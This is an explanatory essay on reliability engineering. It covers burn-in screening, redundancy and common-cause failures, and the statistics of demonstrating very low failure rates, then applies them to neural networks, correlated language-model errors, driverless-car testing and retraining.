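Suppose that one chip in 100 has a hidden defect and lasts 2,000 hours on average in normal use. At first these weak chips give the batch a failure rate of 5,000 FIT. A week of burn-in ages them by about 13,000 hours, and only one in 700 of them survives. The survivors then contribute about 7 FIT.

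Unlike Duane's process, screening removes bad units without anyone finding out why they failed or changing the design. It therefore can't help with a fault that every unit shares. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions because of a design error. Every chip with that design had the error, and burn-in would not have found it.

### Three ordinary machines instead of one perfect one

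None of these methods takes a jet engine or a rocket to 10^−9 an hour. Redundancy can, because it multiplies small probabilities.

The machine in the opening example reaches a current failure rate of one in 1,000 hours after only 2,500 hours of testing and five failures. Now put three such machines side by side so that any one of them can do the job, and suppose that they fail independently. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is

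0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10^−9

A single machine would have needed 2.5 × 10^15 hours of development to reach the same figure.

This calculation assumes that someone notices and repairs a failed machine within the hour. If mechanics check two machines every hour, both will be down about once per million hours. If they check only every 100 hours, each machine has about a 10 per cent chance of failing between checks, so both fail in about one interval in 100, or once per 10,000 hours. That is 100 times as often, so the benefit of redundancy depends on frequent maintenance.

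It also matters whether a failure is obvious. A stopped engine is easy to notice, but a computer can give a wrong number that looks normal. To catch such errors, engineers compare three computers and use the majority result, but this method fails when two are wrong. If each computer fails once per 1,000 hours, two fail in the same hour about three times per million hours, which is 3,000 times as often as all three do.

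The same arithmetic explains why regulators let twin-engine aircraft cross oceans. An eight-hour flight on two engines adds up to 16 engine hours. At 10 shutdowns per million engine hours, an engine shuts down on about one flight in 6,200, or roughly once a week with 1,000 such flights a day, as Defense Daily calculated. If the other engine then has to run for three more hours, the chance that it also stops is 0.00003. Multiplying the two chances gives about 5 × 10^−9 per flight, or 6 × 10^−10 per flight hour, which is below 10^−9.

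At the 1960s rate of 400 shutdowns per million hours, the result would be close to one double failure per million flight hours. The shutdown rate of a single engine fell by a factor of 40 between the two cases, which cut the double-failure rate by a factor of 1,600. When two engines fail independently, any reduction in the single-engine rate from fixes or better materials is squared in the double-failure rate.

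### When everything fails at once

Failures are rarely fully independent. When one cause disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three lost their oil in flight, and the crew landed only because they restarted one. Volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982, and a flock of geese disabled both engines of an Airbus over New York in 2009.

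Let g be the share of a machine's failures whose cause also disables all its backups, and p the failure rate of one machine. With k machines, the rate at which all fail together is about

g · p + ((1 − g) · p)^k

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the first doesn't change. The table gives total failures per billion hours for a machine that fails once in 1,000 hours.

| Machines | No common causes | g = 0.1% | g = 1% | g = 10% |
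|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, redundancy improves the system at most 100-fold, however many machines there are. In the twin-engine example, the total rate of losing both engines stays below 10^−9 an hour only if fewer than one shutdown in 50,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. Rules for long flights therefore restrict a mechanic from doing the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. For the same reason, engineers physically separate backups and sometimes build them differently. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, with different hardware and with software from separate teams.

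A fault in a shared design is the hardest common cause of failure to exclude. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two serious failures of its new lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had expected a battery to give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the fleet's first 100,000. *ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* (2013), which discusses the case, argues that regulators should extend permission for new technology step by step as evidence accumulates, as they did for twin-engine flights.

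Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students working independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. They ran every version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs were hard and different people made mistakes on the same ones.

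### Which methods carry over to neural networks

| Method | Hardware example | Nearest equivalent for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing service failures | Removing the cracked sensor line | Retraining on errors, which can break other answers |
| Better materials and margins | A stronger strut | More varied data or a larger network |
| Screening | Burn-in of chips | Rejecting poor training runs, or declining doubtful answers |
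| Maintenance | Engine inspections | Watching for changes in the inputs |
| New generation | GE90 in place of 1960s engines | A new model trained from scratch |
| Redundancy | A second engine | A second network, or a check of another kind |

Of the methods that made hardware reliable, margins and screening have the weakest equivalents in neural networks. An engineer can design a strut to carry five times its expected load and confirm the margin by testing samples until they break. A larger network usually has a lower average error, but nobody can say by what factor it exceeds the demands of a particular input.

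Screening works on chips because individual units differ, whereas every copy of a network has the same parameters. If one car's network fails to recognise an overturned lorry, every car in the fleet with the same software will probably fail in the same situation. Every fault in a network is a design fault, like the Pentium's. A developer can train several networks and discard the worst, but this selects for low average error, which gives little information about rare failures.

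Improving reliability through new generations carries over more easily to language models, since each new model benefits from more data and better training methods, much as new engines benefited from better materials. But the rockets and the 787 show that relying on this is risky, as do negative flips, where a new version of a language model fails on inputs the old version handled correctly.

Redundancy could improve reliability the most, because it could combine two or three fairly good networks into one very reliable system. This depends on whether the networks' errors are independent.

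### Do separately trained networks fail independently?

The available measurements indicate that language models, at least, do not make errors independently. If two models guessed at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

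The comparison with the best model is somewhat unfair to voting, because a vote counts weak and strong models equally. The benchmark also puts too much weight on at least one model being right on 98.4 per cent of questions. If each question has four options, 15 models guessing at random would achieve 98.7 per cent. The 87 per cent agreement is stronger evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers across large sets of models. Some of this is easy to explain, since one pair with 97 per cent agreement consisted of a model and another built from it. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so they may share an undisclosed origin. Known features, such as accuracy, explained between 34 and 62 per cent of the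 variation in agreement.

The same study found that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors. If this continues, the benefit of a second network will shrink as networks improve. The correlation may rise because better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on hard or badly written ones. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise it, because two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error.

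*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values had less influence. An audit in the paper flagged 5.5 per cent of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

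A correlation of 0.65 takes away most of the benefit of averaging. The typical error of an average of 15 estimates is 26 per cent of a single estimate's error if the estimates are independent, but 82 per cent if their correlation is 0.65. In the study's comparison, averaging across models reduced the shared bias by a factor of 1.00 to 1.65, compared with the 2.8 to 3.9 expected under independence. Repeated answers from one model did vary independently around that model's average, so asking again removes random variation but not the shared error.

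For right-or-wrong answers, correlation has the same effect as a common cause. If each of two networks errs with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two networks each err once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong about once in 200, so adding the second network only halves the error rate. When each network's error rate p is very small, the chance that both are wrong is close to ρ · p, where ρ is the correlation, so ρ has the same role as g.

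Some pairs of models can be more likely to fail together than others, and developers could use this to choose better pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure it. Each model answers every question five times. The answers of two models are then paired, the pairs in which both are right are discarded, and the measure is how many of the rest are the same wrong answer. The paper reports that differences in how models were produced predict how often they fail together.

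All of these studies used questions that models often get wrong. None measured whether models share errors that occur once in a million cases, which would take an enormous test. The vision networks in a car also may not behave like language models answering exam questions. But the reasons for expecting shared errors, such as similar training data and inputs that are hard for any learner, apply to those networks too.

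Hardware engineers would use a backup that works on a different principle from the main system. A car could combine a camera network with a radar that triggers the brakes for any solid object ahead, whether or not the network recognises it. If the network misses one obstacle in 10,000, the radar must miss no more than one in 100,000 of those same obstacles for the combined rate to reach one in a billion. Heavy snow that defeated both sensors would bring the radar to that limit if it caused just one in 100,000 of the network's misses.

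## What testing can prove about very low failure rates

The camera network and radar that together miss one obstacle in a billion are hypothetical. Their combined failure rate is the product of two estimates, and nobody has tested it on billions of obstacles. A system can have a very low failure rate without anyone being able to show it. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988), a later report for NASA, gave the example of bridges, some of which proved extremely reliable, but only through their service history. Miller thought such reliability might be easier to achieve than to verify in advance.

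### A test without failures

Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). A tester who wants to claim a rate below r chooses T so that a system with a rate of r or worse would seldom get through. If C is the required confidence, that chance must be at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 1 − C gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / r

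At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, so the test must last three times as long as the MTBF the tester wants to claim.

| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 10^−5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10^−7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10^−9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

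Raising the confidence level adds little test time by comparison. Miller puts the testing needed to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours with 99 per cent confidence at 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years.

He also explained that the aviation target comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which used 10^−9 an hour for events so improbable that they should not happen in the lifetime of a fleet. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day for 30 years accumulate about 100 million hours, so an event with that rate has about a 10 per cent chance of happening. The test therefore has to be 30 times as long as the fleet's service. Even if the fleet retired without such a failure, its record would only support a rate of 3 × 10^−8 an hour.

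A system that just meets the target will probably not pass the test. With a failure rate of exactly 10^−9 per hour, it has only a 5 per cent chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a failure rate 28 times lower.

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3.0 billion hours to 4.7 billion, and a second raises it to 6.3 billion. But these totals apply only if the engineers leave the design unchanged. In a flight-control program, they would fix any fault they found, and the fix may not work or may add another fault. Miller's cautious approach was to treat the corrected program as a new one, which restarts the count of test hours at zero.

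### An even chance of lasting as long again

Failure-free hours can also be used to predict how long a system will keep running. Suppose an assessor knows so little about the failure rate that every value seemed equally likely before the test. After t hours without a failure, Bayes's rule gives the rate a probability density of t · e^(−rt). The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−rs) over this density:

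∫ t · e^(−rt) · e^(−rs) dr = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of failing in the next hour is about one in 1,000, and reducing that to one in a billion would take about a billion failure-free hours.

The exact odds depend on which prior the assessor uses to represent ignorance of the failure rate. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to low rates and raises the chance of lasting as long again without failure to 71 per cent. That increase matters little when the evidence falls short by a factor of a million.

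### Why growth curves do not shorten the test

A growth model uses the failures as well as the hours, but it still needs long testing to show a very low failure rate. Crow's estimate of the current failure rate is β · F/T, so the current MTBF is T/(β · F). After more than a few failures, this is only a small fraction of the test time. Miller reported an observation by the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood that in one well-known set of software failures, the current time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the total test time.

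Engineers would thus have to test for much more than a billion hours to estimate an MTBF of a billion hours from a growth curve. The machine that improved at Duane's slope of 0.5 needed 2.5 × 10^15 hours, nearly a million times as long as the failure-free test. But the failure-free test works only for a system that already had the low failure rate when testing began.

Engineers could extend the curve beyond the test, but Miller showed that the test data may constrain it very little. He simulated a program that never improved and failed about 50 times in 100 units of time. A formula for an improving program fitted those failures about as well as a constant failure rate did. Over the next 100 units, the constant rate predicts 50 failures and the improving curve about 27. Between times 100 and 500, they predict 200 and 75.

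In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli accepted, for the sake of argument, that a trend in failure rates could be extrapolated to very low values. They used results from experiments in which Nagel debugged the same programs repeatedly. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, for a program that handles ten inputs a second. The line reached that target after 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

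Faster testing helps when a program rarely has to act. If it handles one input a minute and testers can run it at 1,000 times normal speed, the testing time falls to between 19 and 66 years. But Butler and Finelli considered this case unusual, because real-time programs tend to use all available computing power and testers still have to check whether each answer is right.

### Why redundancy does not shorten it either

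By the failure-free formula, showing that the radar misses at most one in 100,000 of the obstacles the network misses would take 300,000 such obstacles without a radar miss. The network misses one obstacle in 10,000, so cars would have to meet three billion obstacles to produce those 300,000, as many as a direct test of the combined system requires.

Butler and Finelli, who credited Miller with the argument, made the same point about separately written programs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore prove that programs share errors, but they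 cannot rule out shared errors at such low failure rates.

For the car, engineers can partly get around this by looking for obstacles that the network misses, in recordings or on a test track, and testing the radar on those alone. How good the result is depends on how closely the misses they collect resemble the ones that would happen on the road.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reviewed growth models, failure-free tests, redundancy and good engineering practice. They found that none of these alone could show that a system met the most demanding requirements. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often still fell short by several powers of ten. Society could then decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding target.

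Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the lowest failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. They rejected the common reading that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but thought its basic message still held. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had required a protection system that failed at most once in 10 million demands. The requirement for a proposed newer reactor was one in a billion, but methods for demonstrating such a rate had not improved to match.

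### How many miles would match human drivers

Cars have an easier target than aircraft. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or about one per three million hours at 30 miles an hour. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence, according to the failure-free formula. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

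The answer varies inversely with the human rate, which changes from year to year. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement would be 250 million miles. Proving an improvement takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. If A is the human death rate and B the car's, the miles needed are about

B · (1.645 / (A − B))²

For a car that is 20 per cent safer than a human, the formula gives 5 billion test miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that this kind of formula relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small here, because about 43 people would die during the test. An exact calculation for that many deaths gives 5.1 billion miles.

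Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can show a low injury rate much sooner than a low death rate. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate below the 2013 human rate of 77 per 100 million miles. This is why Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles could support a comparison of injury crashes. Even if nobody had died, the same miles would show only that the death rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

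### What a large fleet adds

Testing a fleet of cars in parallel suits neural networks well because every car with the same software runs the same parameters, which makes the fleet's combined miles evidence about one system. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a network installed in 1 per cent of their cars would cover 275 million miles in about three days.

The public takes the risk before this evidence exists. If the network were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die in those three days. Developers can limit the damage by starting with a small deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues in which each stage of deployment is only as large as the safe operation so far can justify. Regulators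 extended twin-engine flights over oceans in a similar way.

Simulation adds test miles without the danger, and Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion by 2020. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. But confidence in the results then depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the method used to judge whether each outcome was correct. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a simulator leaves out some fatal situation, running more miles in it cannot remove that doubt.

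### What earlier evidence adds

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what an assessor knows about a car beyond its miles. Bayesian methods can include this other evidence, such as design reviews, simulations and the record of similar systems. In Miller's example, an assessor is at first 99 per cent confident that a program is perfect and gives a 1 per cent chance that it fails, on average, once in a million runs. The expected failure rate is therefore 10^−8. About 2.3 million runs without a failure reduce it to 10^−9, whereas a test without prior evidence would need billions of runs.

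This approach needs less testing because its prior assumes that the software is either perfect or has a fault that a few million runs would expose. Miller concluded that software needs no test data if it is judged good enough beforehand, but a great deal if it is judged not quite good enough.

Conservative Bayesian inference tries to prevent hidden optimism of this kind. The assessor states only what the evidence can support, for example that there is a probability θ (theta) that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε (epsilon). The method then searches all the distributions consistent with that statement for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a test of n failure-free miles and a claimed rate p, the worst case puts the good systems exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p. The odds that the claim is true are then

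C/(1 − C) = θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n · (p − ε))

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the claim that a self-driving car's death rate matches that of human drivers, where the goal is a rate 100 times lower. If assessors are 90 per cent confident before testing that the car meets the goal, it needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If they are 10 per cent confident, it needs 476 million. The method can never support a rate lower than the goal, however long the test.

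Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. If an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the rate is 100 times lower, the test shrinks to about 750 million hours, or 86,000 years. That test raises the odds in favour of the lower rate only from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor who started at 95 per cent confidence would need no test, so nearly all the assurance has to come from sources other than the test.

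Under this method, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst case assumes that a good car could be so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car isn't a good one. Much of the increase depends on this assumption. If every good car only just met the goal, the requirement after one death would be about 500 million miles.

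Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to tests whose outcomes may depend on one another. They found that operational testing is worthwhile only if the assessor already has a minimum level of confidence in the system. Below that level, even favourable results eventually make the assessor less confident.

### What aviation does about software

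Aviation has a target of 10^−9 but does not require a test showing that software meets it. Miller quoted the committee behind DO-178A, an early edition of the airborne software standard. The committee had looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors, found none it could trust, and set no numerical requirement. Certification relies instead on analysing the aircraft's architecture and on strict rules for writing, reviewing and testing the program.

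The airliners' record is evidence that this works for conventional flight software. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability, and that hardly anyone has measured how much each practice contributes. For instance, nobody collects figures on how often a mathematically "proved" property turns out to be false.

The method is harder to apply to a neural network because engineers can't trace a parameter's value back to a written requirement, as they can with a line of flight software. Road-vehicle standards are beginning to address this. Salako and Muhammad list ISO/PAS 8800, which extends the existing standards to AI components, and UL 4600, which sets out how to examine the evidence for an autonomous vehicle's safety. These standards can help developers organize their arguments, but developers still have to find evidence about rare failures.

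### What survives retraining

Test results support a claim only about the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, and developers may update car software too often for any version to accumulate enough miles. The templates suggest using growth models to estimate how reliable the next version will be. Zhao and colleagues accept such models for planning but not for safety claims. Waymo's disengagements came more than twice as often as the fitted line implied, which is a good reason for caution.

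Zhao and colleagues carry evidence from the old version over to the new one through a single judgement, the probability φ (phi) that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse, φ | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

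At 80 per cent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its goal, but has only the weaker comparison for the new one. At 99 per cent, the number of miles needed is moderate, but every update needs that many. Waymo's driverless cars averaged about 3.3 million miles a month between its two crash comparisons, and at that pace each update would need nearly six months of driving before the next one.

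A developer also has to justify the 99 per cent. By the failure-free formula, the developer needs about 300 updates, none of them harmful, to show from experience that fewer than one update in 100 makes a car more dangerous. But confirming that even one update didn't raise the death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles on that version. Average test error is a poor substitute for those miles, since language models have improved on average while failing problems their predecessors solved.

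Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, list retraining among the changes that put old evidence in doubt, but they analyse an easier case, the same car moving from winter to summer driving. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The assessor can use data to support the claim that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of summer scenarios and 14 per cent of winter ones. No such measurement is available after retraining, because the roads stay the same and the network's responses to them change. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

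Other kinds of evidence survive retraining better than failure-free miles do:

| Evidence from the old version | Value for the retrained one |
|---|---|
| Failure-free miles | Limited by confidence that the new version is no worse |
| Recorded crashes and near misses | Reusable as test cases, which the new version must take again |
| Frequencies of weather, traffic and road types | Still valid if the cars drive in the same places |
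| Tests of brakes, sensors and computers | Still valid if the update doesn't affect them |
| Tests of a separate safety monitor | Still valid for the errors that the old network made |

The safety monitor is the most promising option. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop could avoid machine learning, so that engineers could verify it by conventional methods. If it catches most of the dangerous errors, the whole car's failure rate may stay roughly constant while the network changes.

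Engineers need detailed records to measure how well a monitor works. A monitor can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is. Salako and Muhammad show that recording both simply as failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use the records cautiously. Unnecessary braking is also hard to identify because nobody sees what would have happened if the car had not stopped, so developers have to simulate it.

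Retraining can also change which errors reach the monitor. A radar that detected all 300,000 obstacles missed by one version of the network has not been tested on the obstacles that the next version will miss.
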